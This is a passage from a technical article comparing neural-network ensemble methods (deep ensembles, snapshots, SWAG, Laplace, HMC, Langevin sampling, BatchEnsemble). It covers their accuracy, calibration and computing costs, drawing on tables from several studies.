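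The Laplace approximation needs no such training, because the curvature of the loss sets the width of its bell curve. If the loss has a curvature of 100 along one weight and 4 along another, the variances are 1/100 and 1/4, so the standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.5. The less a weight affects the loss, the more it can vary. For a million weights, the full table of curvatures would have a trillion entries. K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, replaces each layer's part of the table with the product of two much smaller tables. Ashukha and colleagues also rescaled the noise by a factor they chose using held-out images.

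### The scores

These DEE scores are for 50 members on ImageNet and 100 on CIFAR:

| | ImageNet, ResNet50 | CIFAR-100, ResNet164 | CIFAR-10, VGG16 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot ensemble | 4.2 | 6.3 | 33.8 | 100 |
| Cyclical SGLD | – | 13.3 | 10.5 | 4.1 |
| FGE | 1.5 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 3.2 |
| SWAG | – | 3.8 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Variational inference | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| K-FAC Laplace | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
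| Dropout | – | – | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Single network | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

With one exception, ensembles of 50 or 100 members performed only as well as far fewer independent networks. Methods that add noise around one solution did worst, and drawing more samples hardly helped. For ResNet164 on CIFAR-100, increasing the samples from 10 to 100 raised variational inference's DEE only from 1.4 to 1.6. FGE and SWAG, which use weights from many points on one training trajectory, did better. With many members, snapshots and cyclical SGLD usually did best. When Ashukha and colleagues based the DEE on other metrics, the scores changed but the ranking of the methods did not.

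Gillis and Trappenberg note that the apparent advantage of deep ensembles narrows once the members are calibrated. Relative to other ensembles, however, deep ensembles can gain from calibration. For VGG16 and the WideResNet on CIFAR-100, they ranked first only after temperature scaling.

Snapshots beat cyclical SGLD with all four architectures on CIFAR-10. Ashukha and colleagues attribute this mostly to the snapshots' larger training budget. But on CIFAR-100, cyclical SGLD did better with both ResNets and narrowly better with VGG16, despite less than half as much training. So training budget can't fully explain the differences between the two methods.

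With few members, the order can be quite different. For ResNet164 on CIFAR-100, the scores were:

| Members | 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot ensemble | 1.0 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 6.3 |
| Cyclical SGLD | 1.0 | 2.0 | 6.8 | 13.3 |
| FGE | 1.6 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| SWAG | 1.0 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 3.8 |

Few developers would average 100 networks, so the column for ten members is probably the most useful. The local methods FGE and SWAG are ahead in that column. Across the eight CIFAR combinations, ten snapshots were worth between 1.9 and 5.4 independent networks.

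An ensemble can have a low DEE because its members are weak, not only because they are similar. One snapshot of ResNet164 had an error of 8.06% on CIFAR-10, against 4.52% for an ordinary network. Averaging five snapshots reduced the error to 4.50%, a much larger reduction than averaging five independent networks gave (from 4.53% to 3.51%). Even so, the five snapshots had a DEE of only 1.1. Averaging had to make up for each member's short training before it could improve on one ordinary network.

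### When snapshots matched 100 independent networks

The exception is the WideResNet on CIFAR-10. Its DEE was 2.5 with 10 snapshots, 30.6 with 50, and 100 with about 70, the highest score in the study's tables.

Ashukha and colleagues suggest that the independent networks were underfitted. Longer training or a different learning-rate schedule might have improved them, and the cosine cycles of the snapshots may suit this architecture better. If so, the score of 100 reflects the underfitting of the independent networks more than the variety of the snapshots. The snapshots' lead didn't extend to accuracy. With 100 members, their error was 2.89%, compared with 2.83% for the deep ensemble.

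Another reason is that large deep ensembles perform very similarly. On ImageNet, an improvement of 0.001 in the negative log-likelihood adds about 0.015 to the DEE between one and two networks, 0.1 between four and five, and over two on average between 10 and 50. Chance therefore has a large effect on high DEEs. The deep ensemble of 100 WideResNets on CIFAR-10, for example, had a DEE of only 86 because 86 networks had already done as well. A difference between DEEs of 86 and 100 means little, while one between 1.5 and 3 is substantial.

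### Training cost and prediction cost

The snapshot ensembles in these tables did not come from a single training run of ordinary length. Each cycle took 40 epochs on CIFAR and 45 on ImageNet, so 100 snapshots on CIFAR took 4,000 epochs. The following table compares the amount of training for several ensembles with their DEE. An ordinary run here means 300 epochs for ResNet164, 400 for VGG16, and 90 for ResNet50, the number Huang and colleagues used for a single network on ImageNet.

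| | Members | Epochs | Ordinary runs | DEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGE, ResNet164, CIFAR-100 | 10 | 200 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| FGE, ResNet164, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 560 | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| Cyclical SGLD, ResNet164, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 1,700 | 5.7 | 13.3 |
| Snapshots, ResNet164, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 4,000 | 13.3 | 6.3 |
| Snapshots, VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 4,000 | 10 | 33.8 |
| Snapshots, ResNet50, ImageNet | 50 | 2,250 | 25 | 4.2 |

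An ensemble saves training if its DEE is higher than the number of independent networks that could be trained in the same number of epochs. FGE, cyclical SGLD and the snapshots of VGG16 met this condition. But 100 snapshots of ResNet164 took as much training as 13 independent networks and had a DEE of only six. On ImageNet, the snapshots took as much training as 25 independent networks and had a DEE of four. The first ten of these took as many epochs as five independent networks and had a DEE of 3.2.

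On average across the CIFAR architectures, snapshots, cyclical SGLD and FGE needed a half to a fifth as many training epochs as equally good deep ensembles, but up to 25 times as much computation to make predictions. To match a deep ensemble of about five ResNet164s on CIFAR-100, FGE has to store 100 networks and run all of them on every image.

Whether the 100 FGE members take less total computing than five independent networks depends on how many images they will classify. Suppose that training on one image takes as much computing as three predictions, a common rule of thumb. Training the five independent networks takes 1,500 epochs of 50,000 images, 940 epochs more than training the FGE members. FGE therefore saves as much computing in training as 141 million single-network predictions would take. But it needs 95 more predictions for each image it classifies, which uses up the saving after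 about 1.5 million images.

These comparisons assume conventional training. Ashukha and colleagues left out techniques that speed up training or compress an ensemble into one network, and these could considerably change how much computation the methods need.

### Test-time augmentation

Most image classifiers train on randomly altered copies of their images, such as cropped or mirrored ones. Test-time augmentation makes such copies of the test image and averages their predictions. Each copy adds one prediction for a single network, but each member of an ensemble can process its own altered copy instead of the original, so the number of predictions stays the same.

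On ImageNet, with random crops and mirroring, Ashukha and colleagues measured these negative calibrated log-likelihoods:

| Predictions per image | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, augmented | 0.900 | 0.851 | 0.805 |
| Variational inference, augmented | 0.905 | 0.851 | 0.805 |
| K-FAC Laplace, augmented | 0.906 | 0.855 | 0.809 |
| Deep ensemble, not augmented | 0.823 | 0.805 | 0.788 |
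| Deep ensemble, augmented | 0.855 | 0.793 | 0.739 |

The single network scored 0.938 without augmentation and 0.805 with 50 randomly augmented copies of each image. The second score equals that of ten independent networks without augmentation and is better than that of 50 unaugmented snapshots. Using the copies takes five times as many predictions as the ten networks, but only one training run and one stored network. It also lowered the error rate from 23.86% to 21.06%, which is between the rates for five and ten independent networks.

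Variational inference and K-FAC Laplace did no better than a single network when all three used augmentation. Adding noise to the weights gave no benefit beyond that of the random crops.

Deep ensembles gained only when they were large enough. A developer with five networks should therefore run each one on the ordinary central crop, unless there is enough computing power to run every network on several copies of the image.

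Gains were smaller on CIFAR, probably because its tiny images allow less variety. Augmentation helped single networks there, but it slightly worsened ten-member deep ensembles on CIFAR-10, from 0.148 to 0.152 for VGG16 and from 0.095 to 0.098 for WideResNet.

Research on conformal prediction suggests one reason why the log-likelihood improves. A conformal classifier outputs a set of classes that contains the true one with a guaranteed probability, such as 95%. *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* (Shanmugam, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that augmentation made these sets 10% smaller on average on ordinary test data. For ImageNet with a 95% guarantee, the average set shrank from 5.6 classes to 4.9. The paper also found that augmentation raises the probability of the true class even when the network considers it unlikely, for example by moving it from 200th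 place to 100th. Such a change improves the log-likelihood without affecting accuracy.

Shanmugam and colleagues also used labelled images they had set aside to learn how much weight to give each alteration. Blurring, shearing and reduced sharpness consistently got a weight of zero, so not every alteration is useful.

Augmentation can also lower accuracy sharply. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (Medeiros, 2026) tested four models on three sets of 28×28-pixel medical images. Averaging predictions over 50 altered copies of each image lowered accuracy in 11 of the 12 cases. The largest drop was from 87.0% to 55.4%, for a ResNet-18 on images of bowel tissue. The only improvement was 1.6 points, for the same architecture on skin lesions.

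Medeiros mainly blames batch normalisation, because its stored averages came from unaltered training images. This can't be the only cause, since logistic regression doesn't use batch normalisation and still lost 5 and 8 points on two of the datasets. Recomputing the averages improved the results on blood cells but worsened them on bowel tissue. Low resolution doesn't fully explain the losses either, since CIFAR images are hardly larger. The most important difference is probably that these models had never trained on altered images, while those of Ashukha and colleagues had. Test-time augmentation is therefore sensible to try first for a network that trained with the same alterations, but it needs checking on held-out images.

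Random crops also don't add new solutions. A network that recognises foxes only by their ears will do so on every crop, so if the ears are hidden, all 50 predictions can be wrong. The DEE shows only that such a network matches ten independent ones in calibrated log-likelihood on ordinary test data.

### Better reference networks lower the score

A DEE depends on the independent networks as much as on the method under test. In the table for ResNet164 on CIFAR-100, a single FGE network has a DEE of 1.6. One network can't contain more than one solution, so this score must come from better training. The FGE network has a negative calibrated log-likelihood of 0.765, against 0.819 for the independent networks. Better training presumably also explains part of FGE's score of 3.0 with ten members.

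A larger example comes from Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*. They trained two architectures, called U-Sleep and CNN-GRU, to tell from electrical recordings whether a mouse is awake, in REM sleep or in non-REM sleep. They then tested the networks on similar recordings and on five groups of recordings that differed in laboratory, genotype or species. These are some of the negative log-likelihoods, without temperature scaling:

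| | U-Sleep, similar data | CNN-GRU, similar data | U-Sleep, shifted data | CNN-GRU, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.186 | 0.161 | 0.481 | 0.423 |
| Laplace, last layer only | 0.186 | 0.161 | 0.481 | 0.423 |
| Variational inference | 0.213 | 0.172 | 0.415 | 0.390 |
| One network with averaged weights (SWA) | 0.141 | 0.135 | 0.435 | 0.396 |
| SWAG | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.376 | 0.361 |
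| Ten independent networks | 0.142 | 0.141 | 0.299 | 0.347 |
| Ten independent SWA networks | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.315 | 0.382 |

On similar data, one SWA network did at least as well as ten ordinary networks, so its DEE would be 10 or more. But SWA starts from a trained network and trains it further. If the independent networks had also used SWA, the same network would have a DEE of 1. Fitting a temperature doesn't explain the gap, because it improved the single networks only to 0.185 and 0.157.

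DEE scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same independent networks. For example, *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (2021) and *Traversing Between Modes in Function Space for Fast Ensembling* (2023) both report DEE, but a score of 3 in one may not be equivalent to a score of 3 in the other.

The methods' settings also affect their scores. Ashukha and colleagues mostly reused the settings from the original papers, although the best settings may depend on the size of the ensemble. Huang and colleagues chose their snapshot cycles for ensembles of about five members, not 100. For cyclical SGLD, Ashukha and colleagues found that adding noise for three epochs per cycle worked much better on CIFAR-10 than the original ten, so they used three. The other methods may have scored low partly because they were not tuned in this way.

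The DEE is least useful where adding independent networks brings little benefit. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found only modest gains from ensembles of networks that process graphs, such as molecules. If ten networks are hardly better than one, a tiny improvement in log-likelihood can raise the DEE from 1 to 10. It's best to report the log-likelihood next to the DEE, so that readers can see how large an improvement the DEE represents.

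### Combining local sampling with independent networks

Sampling around one solution helps little by itself, but it might still improve each member of a deep ensemble. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues tested this on images, film reviews and molecules in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025). They trained 30 networks for each dataset and architecture, added SWAG or a last-layer Laplace approximation to each network, and built ensembles of up to 20.

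In-domain, the additions helped small ensembles but generally not large ones. When Jordahn and colleagues ranked five methods by log-likelihood, from 1 for the best to 5 for the worst, the average ranks were:

| Networks in the ensemble | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain networks | 4.6 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Networks with SWAG | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.1 |

Drawing more samples didn't change this. Narrowing the bell curves improved the log-likelihood in nearly every case Jordahn and colleagues tried, so the curves had been too wide for use in an ensemble. They had tuned the width of each network's curve separately, which is a form of calibration, and averaging calibrated members tends to make an ensemble underconfident. They didn't apply temperature scaling to the ensembles, so part of the disadvantage might disappear in a calibrated comparison.

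SWAG also needs roughly 100 times as much memory as a plain network when it stores 100 directions, as Jordahn and colleagues did for most networks. That memory could hold many more independent networks instead. The last-layer Laplace approximation needs far less extra memory and may be worthwhile for an ensemble of two.

### In-domain scores and changed data

Ashukha and colleagues calculated the DEE only on ordinary test data, which can miss large differences between methods on shifted data. On sleep recordings similar to the training data, a single SWA network matched ten independent networks. On shifted recordings, ten independent U-Sleep networks did far better than the single SWA network (0.299 against 0.435). With CNN-GRU, the gap was smaller (0.347 against 0.396) and within the variation between training runs.

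*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) compared many single image classifiers and deep ensembles on ordinary and shifted data, with more reassuring results. Models with the same in-domain log-likelihood or Brier score had similar scores on the shifted data, whether they were single models or ensembles. If this were always true, an in-domain DEE would be a good guide to performance on shifted data.

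The U-Sleep results are a counterexample, though they come from one task with five small groups of shifted recordings. The two findings are compatible if in-domain scores predict the overall trend but not each method's result. SWAG and SWA also had almost equal scores on in-domain recordings, yet SWAG did better on the shifted ones with both architectures. Jordahn and colleagues similarly found that, in large ensembles, local sampling slightly improved detection of unfamiliar data but worsened in-domain log-likelihood.

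Anyone who expects the data to change can also calculate the DEE on a shifted test set. The formula stays the same, but the independent networks have to be scored on the shifted data too. The temperature is still fitted on ordinary data, because labelled examples of the future shift are rarely available.

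## Alternatives to training several networks independently

The last section compared other methods with independently trained networks, but training networks independently may not be the best use of the computing and memory it takes. A developer could instead sample the posterior more carefully, sample around each of several solutions, have the ensemble members share most of their weights, or train one larger network.

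### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as a reference

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is the closest anyone has come to drawing weights from the actual posterior of a modern network. It treats the weights $\theta$ as the position of a ball rolling over the loss landscape. The ball also has a momentum $m$, with one number per weight, and its total energy is

$$H(\theta, m) = -\log p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) + \tfrac12\lVert m\rVert^2$$

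where $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data. Each new sample takes three steps:

1. Draw a random momentum from a bell curve.
2. Let the ball roll for many small steps of size $\epsilon$. Each one updates the momentum by half a step using the slope of the landscape, moves the weights by $\epsilon m$, and then updates the momentum by another half step.
3. Compare the energy at the end with the energy at the start. If it has risen by $\Delta H$, accept the new weights with probability $e^{-\Delta H}$, and otherwise keep the old ones. If it has fallen, always accept.

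Exact, continuous motion would conserve the energy, so $\Delta H$ measures the error from using finite steps. For a single weight with a standard normal posterior, starting at $\theta = 1$ and $m = 1$, one step with $\epsilon = 0.5$ leads to $\theta = 1.375$ and $m = 0.406$. The energy rises from 1 to 1.028, so HMC accepts the move with a probability of 97%. With millions of weights these errors add up, so the steps have to be much shorter.

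Every small step needs the slope over the whole training set, which takes as much computation as an epoch of training. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used tens of thousands of these passes to draw a single sample, and ran them on hundreds of specialised chips. They wanted to know what results an accurate posterior would give with enough computation, not to propose a practical method.

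On ordinary test data, sampling by Izmailov and colleagues gave better results than both standard training and deep ensembles. This contradicted *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel and colleagues, 2020), which found that careful sampling gave systematically worse predictions than simpler methods, and that a "cold" posterior, sharpened artificially around its peaks, gave better ones. Izmailov and colleagues left out data augmentation and found little need for sharpening. They attributed most of the earlier effect to augmentation. Randomly altered copies of an image are not independent new examples, so the usual formula for the posterior no longer applies to them.

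On corrupted images, however, HMC did surprisingly badly. In a follow-up, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021), Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues traced part of the problem to inputs that never vary in training. In pictures of handwritten digits, for example, the corner pixels are always black, with a value of zero, so the weights attached to them have no effect on the training loss. The posterior for these weights is therefore the same as the prior, so HMC gives them random values, while ordinary training with weight decay shrinks them towards zero. If noise makes the corner pixels nonzero, it disturbs the HMC samples much more than the ordinary network.

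A more faithful approximation of the posterior isn't necessarily safer, because the prior determines whatever the data leave open. The usual Gaussian prior doesn't encode sensible behaviour on corrupted images.

Izmailov and colleagues also compared HMC's predictions with those of methods that need less computation. Deep ensembles were about as close to HMC as SGLD (the noisy gradient method behind cyclical SGLD) and closer than variational inference. All of them still differed noticeably from HMC, so deep ensembles are "approximately Bayesian" only in a loose sense.

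The results strictly concern the reference samples that long HMC chains produce, which may not represent the posterior exactly. Izmailov and colleagues found that one long chain represented the posterior about as well as several shorter ones, as expected if the chains had explored it thoroughly. But chains that agree may also have missed the same regions, and no test can rule that out in so many dimensions. Their checks also showed better mixing in the predictions than in the weights, though the predictions matter more for an ensemble.

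### Sampling from several trained networks

Much of the computation in sampling goes to finding a good region and moving between regions. In *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025) replace both steps with ordinary training of a deep ensemble, then start one short chain of samples from each member. Because independent training gives different solutions, each chain only has to explore the area around its starting point.

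Their sampler moves through weight space at constant speed and changes only its direction $u$:

$$d\theta = u\,dt, \qquad du = (1 - uu^{\top})\left(\frac{\nabla \log p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})}{d-1}\,dt + \eta\, dW\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of weights and $\eta\,dW$ is random noise. The gradient pulls the direction towards higher posterior probability. The factor $(1-uu^{\top})$ removes the part of the pull that lies along the current direction, so the pull changes the sampler's direction but not its speed. The sampler skips HMC's accept-or-reject step and keeps the energy error small by adjusting the step size.

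Every chain takes 60,000 steps. The first 50,000 are for settling and tuning, and the samples come from the last 10,000. Each step uses two gradient evaluations, so a chain always uses 120,000. The No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a widely used self-tuning form of HMC, needed up to about 1.1 million on the same tasks, and nobody could predict the exact number in advance.

Sommer and colleagues compared the three approaches on tabular regression tasks, using networks with two hidden layers of 16 neurons. The log-likelihoods can be above zero here because they use probability densities. The sampling times come on top of the time for training the deep ensemble:

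| | Bike rentals | Energy use | Protein structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, deep ensemble | 0.390 | 1.227 | −1.024 |
| Log-likelihood, NUTS | 0.625 | 2.072 | −0.760 |
| Log-likelihood, Langevin ensemble | 0.645 | 2.300 | −0.750 |
| Minutes to train the deep ensemble | 5.7 | 0.4 | 12.4 |
| Extra minutes for NUTS | 48.3 | 1.1 | 152.9 |
| Extra minutes for Langevin sampling | 5.4 | 0.75 | 19.5 |

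The Langevin ensemble had a much better log-likelihood than a deep ensemble, but took roughly two to three times the computing time. It also did better on small image networks. For a network with 61,706 weights classifying pictures of clothing, its accuracy was 92.5% and its log-likelihood −0.216, compared with 91.8% and −0.227 for the deep ensemble. One chain from one starting network did about as well as the whole deep ensemble.

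Part of this gain probably comes from extra training rather than better coverage of the posterior. On the energy data, sampling reduced the typical error from 0.120 to 0.034, which is more than one would expect from averaging around a fully trained solution. On handwritten digits, the starting networks averaged only 91.6% accuracy, although small convolutional networks can easily exceed 98%. A fairer test would give the independent ensemble the same extra time, either to train its networks longer or to add more of them.

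The method also needs gradients over the full training set, which rules out large datasets. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, removed this limit by using small batches. The noise in the small-batch gradients replaces the random term in the equation. This avoids bias only if the noise is equally strong in all directions, which it rarely is in a neural network, so they rescale each weight by an estimate of its gradient noise. They also undo any step with an unusually large energy error, a safeguard without which the sampler failed on large networks.

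These are their results for ensembles of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer with 22 million weights on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet:

| | Accuracy | Log-likelihood | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, deep ensemble | 89.95% | −0.303 | 0.155 |
| ResNet-18, cyclical SGLD | 91.40% | −0.258 | 0.126 |
| ResNet-18, Langevin ensemble | 91.35% | −0.260 | 0.126 |
| Transformer, deep ensemble | 76.88% | −0.986 | 0.337 |
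| Transformer, cyclical SGLD | 76.38% | −0.782 | 0.333 |
| Transformer, Langevin ensemble | 77.32% | −0.771 | 0.311 |

The Langevin ensemble beat the deep ensemble in both cases but only tied with cyclical SGLD on CIFAR-10. It is more practical than cyclical SGLD because it needs less tuning.

The deep ensemble in this comparison was weak. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, a single ResNet-18 reached 94.1% on CIFAR-10 after 75 epochs, four points more than the ensemble here. Differences in training, such as augmentation, may account for the gap. For the transformer, the log-likelihood improved a lot while accuracy rose by only 0.4 points, so fitting a temperature might have given much of the same benefit. The results show that sampling can improve on networks trained this way, but they are weak evidence that it would improve on a well-trained, calibrated deep ensemble.

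### Are deep ensembles Bayesian after all?

In the dispute described in the opening section, Wilson and Izmailov held that deep ensembles approximate a Bayesian average. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) argues that the average is exactly Bayesian, but with an unusual prior.

In empirical Bayes, the prior comes from the data. One common rule is to choose the prior $\pi$ that gives the training labels the highest average probability, called the marginal likelihood. For a network with a finite number of possible settings $\theta_1, \theta_2, \dots$, it is

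$$\sum_k \pi(\theta_k)\,p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta_k)$$

The opening section described a network with only three possible settings, which give the training labels probabilities of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01. The marginal likelihood is the average of these probabilities, weighted by the prior. If the prior treats all three settings as equally plausible, the marginal likelihood is 0.0167. Its highest possible value is 0.02, which it reaches only if the prior rules out the third setting. If the prior puts one half on each of the other two, the posterior does too, because both fit the data equally well.

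Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues prove that if the prior can be any distribution, the best priors put all their probability on parameter settings that fit the training data as well as possible, and each such prior equals its own posterior. A deep ensemble trains $M$ networks to fit the data as well as possible and gives each a weight of $1/M$. On this account, those weights are a valid posterior and the averaged prediction is exactly Bayesian.

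The mathematics is sound, but a prior that puts all its weight on the first setting is just as good by this rule. A single network therefore also performs exact Bayesian averaging, and so do five near-copies of it, so the argument can't explain why a deep ensemble beats one network or why its members should differ. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that the rule doesn't determine which of the best priors gives the best uncertainty estimates, and that such a prior may be too strong.

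The result also requires all members to fit the training data equally well. Suppose two networks have average training losses of 0.010 and 0.011 on 50,000 images. The gap adds up to 50 over the training set, so if the two have equal prior weight, the first has a posterior weight $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$, times that of the second. An exact Bayesian average would therefore give the second network almost no weight. Weighting the two equally, as a deep ensemble does, is usually the better choice.

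*A Rigorous Link Between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (Wild and colleagues, 2023) reached the opposite conclusion, that an ensemble is Bayesian only if its members train together with an explicit term that keeps them apart. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues point out that the two results are compatible, because Wild and colleagues assume a prior fixed in advance. Deep ensembles therefore count as Bayesian only if one accepts a prior learned from the same data. For someone choosing a method, it matters more whether keeping the members apart improves their predictions.

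### Repulsion between members

Each member of a deep ensemble moves towards a low point of the loss without regard to the others. With enough members, several may settle on nearly the same function. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles Are Bayesian*, add a force that pushes similar members apart:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \epsilon\left(\nabla\log p(\theta_i\mid\mathcal{D}) - \frac{\sum_j \nabla_{\theta_i} k(\theta_i,\theta_j)}{\sum_j k(\theta_i,\theta_j)}\right)$$

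The function $k$ measures similarity and falls from 1 for identical members towards 0 as they move apart. The second term is the only difference from ordinary training. It makes the members spread out, and in the limit of many members and small steps their distribution approaches the posterior.

Suppose each network has a single weight and $k(a,b) = e^{-(a-b)^2/2}$. If two members have weights 1.0 and 1.2, a force of about 0.1 pushes each away from the other. If their weights are 1 and 5, the force is only 0.001. Real networks with different initial weights are already far apart, so a force between their weights may do very little. It may also separate two networks that compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, which does not change the ensemble's predictions. D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore also tested forces between the networks' outputs, which are more promising.

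Repulsion makes each member's training depend on the other members, so members training on separate machines must exchange information. It can also make them less accurate. The penalty that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used on language models reduced accuracy enough to largely cancel the benefit of the extra diversity.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues trained nearly 600 ensembles of classifiers for *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2024), using methods that encouraged or discouraged differences between members. Encouraging differences could help ensembles of small networks but harmed ensembles of large ones. Discouraging differences often did no harm to ensembles of large networks.

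Large networks are already right and confident on most images, so a penalty that pushes their predictions apart on all images mostly moves them away from correct answers. Suppose two large networks both give the true class a probability of 0.98. The loss of their average prediction is 0.020. If the penalty moves them to 0.99 and 0.90, the loss rises to 0.057. On a hard image where both give the true class 0.40, moving them to 0.70 and 0.20 lowers the loss from 0.92 to 0.80.

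This is consistent with the earlier finding that snapshots are too similar to one another. Independent networks of equal quality do better because they make different mistakes on the images where mistakes are likely, and a penalty can't single out those images in advance.

### Several solutions with samples around each

Multi-SWAG combines independent training with local sampling. Wilson and Izmailov (2020) train several networks independently, fit a SWAG bell curve around each and average predictions over draws from all the curves. With $N$ runs, the distribution over weights is

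$$q(\theta) = \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathcal{N}(\mu_n, \Sigma_n)$$

where $\mu_n$ and $\Sigma_n$ are the centre and spread of the $n$-th curve. A deep ensemble is the special case in which all the curves have shrunk to points.

Multi-SWAG looks best when one counts only training runs. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it had a better log-likelihood than a deep ensemble with the same number of runs, and its lead was largest on the most corrupted images. Wilson and Izmailov also varied the width of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with some labels scrambled. As width increased, the error of a single network rose over part of the range, but Multi-SWAG's error kept falling.

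The comparison leaves out the computation needed for prediction. Five Multi-SWAG runs with 20 draws each require 100 predictions per image, while the deep ensemble requires five. Jordahn and colleagues also found that SWAG's in-domain benefit disappeared in larger ensembles, as discussed in the previous section. Multi-SWAG therefore suits someone who can do only a few training runs but has plenty of computing power for predictions, especially if the data may change.

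### Members that share their weights

BatchEnsemble, which Wen, Tran and Ba introduced in 2020, aims to store an ensemble in little more space than one network. All the members share a weight matrix $W$ in each layer. Member $i$ also has two short vectors of its own, $r_i$ and $s_i$, and uses the weights

$$W_i = W \circ r_i s_i^{\top}$$

where $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. The product $r_i s_i^{\top}$ is a matrix of rank one, which means that its rows are all multiples of one another. For example:

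$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\circ\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\circ\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\2&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\6&4\end{pmatrix}$$

A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights, so four independent members need 1,048,576. In BatchEnsemble, the four members share one weight matrix, and each adds a pair of vectors containing 1,024 numbers in total. This brings the layer to 266,240 numbers, 1.6% more than in a single network.

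The saving restricts how the members can differ. A member can rescale whole rows and columns of the matrix, but it can't double one weight and leave the others unchanged, because no rank-one matrix has a single 2 among ones. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, from January 2026, proves that the combinations of members available to BatchEnsemble are a vanishingly small part of those open to independent networks. Even a small part of such a huge space could contain very different functions, so this proof alone doesn't show that the members will be alike.

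The experiments are stronger evidence. The researchers trained each type of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 75 epochs, with four members per ensemble and five random seeds. The earlier section on uncertainty estimates gave the members' divergence, which was near zero for BatchEnsemble. These are the costs and the main in-domain scores, before temperature scaling:

| | Weights | Training time | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood |
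|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 11.17 million | 15 min | 94.1% | 0.237 |
| Dropout | 11.17 million | 18 min | 93.6% | 0.210 |
| BatchEnsemble | 11.22 million | 61 min | 93.8% | 0.230 |
| Deep ensemble | 44.71 million | 75 min | 95.2% | 0.152 |

BatchEnsemble achieved only 8% of the deep ensemble's improvement in log-likelihood, and it was no more accurate than a single network. It saved memory but hardly any training time, because in this version every member trained on every image. The original version can divide each batch among the members, which is faster but trains each member on fewer images.

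On handwritten digits, the members barely disagreed, and their weights pointed in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of about 1). The researchers also tried a more flexible version for image networks that rescales the weights inside each filter. Its members differed somewhat more, and it detected house numbers better (an AUROC of 0.911 against 0.888), but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 93.1%.

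Wen and colleagues reported better results in 2020 with wider and deeper networks that trained for 250 to 375 epochs. A larger shared network may let the members differ more, but the original experiments didn't measure those differences. The 2026 study suggests that much of the reported gain may have come from network size. Nobody has yet repeated the experiments with the original settings and measured how much the members differ.

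Other methods divide a network instead of rescaling it. Masksembles fixes a small set of masks before training, each of which switches off some of the neurons. If the masks overlap completely, there is only one network, and if they don't overlap at all, the members are separate smaller networks. MIMO (multi-input multi-output) feeds several images into one network at once and trains it to give a separate answer for each. To classify a new image, it feeds in several copies, and one pass returns several predictions. Packed-Ensembles arranges small separate networks inside the layers of one larger network so that they run together.

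Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Torch-Uncertainty*, a software library that implements these methods with common tests, compared them on MUAD, a set of synthetic driving scenes. The task is to assign a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel. The main accuracy score is the mean overlap: for each class, the area that the predicted and true regions share, divided by the area that either covers, averaged over the classes. Each ensemble had four members, and the figures are averages over three runs:

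| | Mean overlap | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error | AUROC, unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 71.6% | 0.18 | 0.005 | 0.813 |
| Dropout | 68.8% | 0.21 | 0.015 | 0.832 |
| MIMO | 71.0% | 0.20 | 0.004 | 0.801 |
| BatchEnsemble | 64.9% | 0.24 | 0.027 | 0.834 |
| Masksembles | 67.6% | 0.21 | 0.021 | 0.833 |
| Packed-Ensembles | 71.9% | 0.19 | 0.019 | 0.826 |
| Deep ensemble | 74.9% | 0.17 | 0.016 | 0.840 |

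None of the methods that share or divide a network had a better log-likelihood than the single network, and only Packed-Ensembles exceeded its overlap, by a small margin. BatchEnsemble and Masksembles detected unfamiliar objects better than the single network, but their segmentation was much worse.

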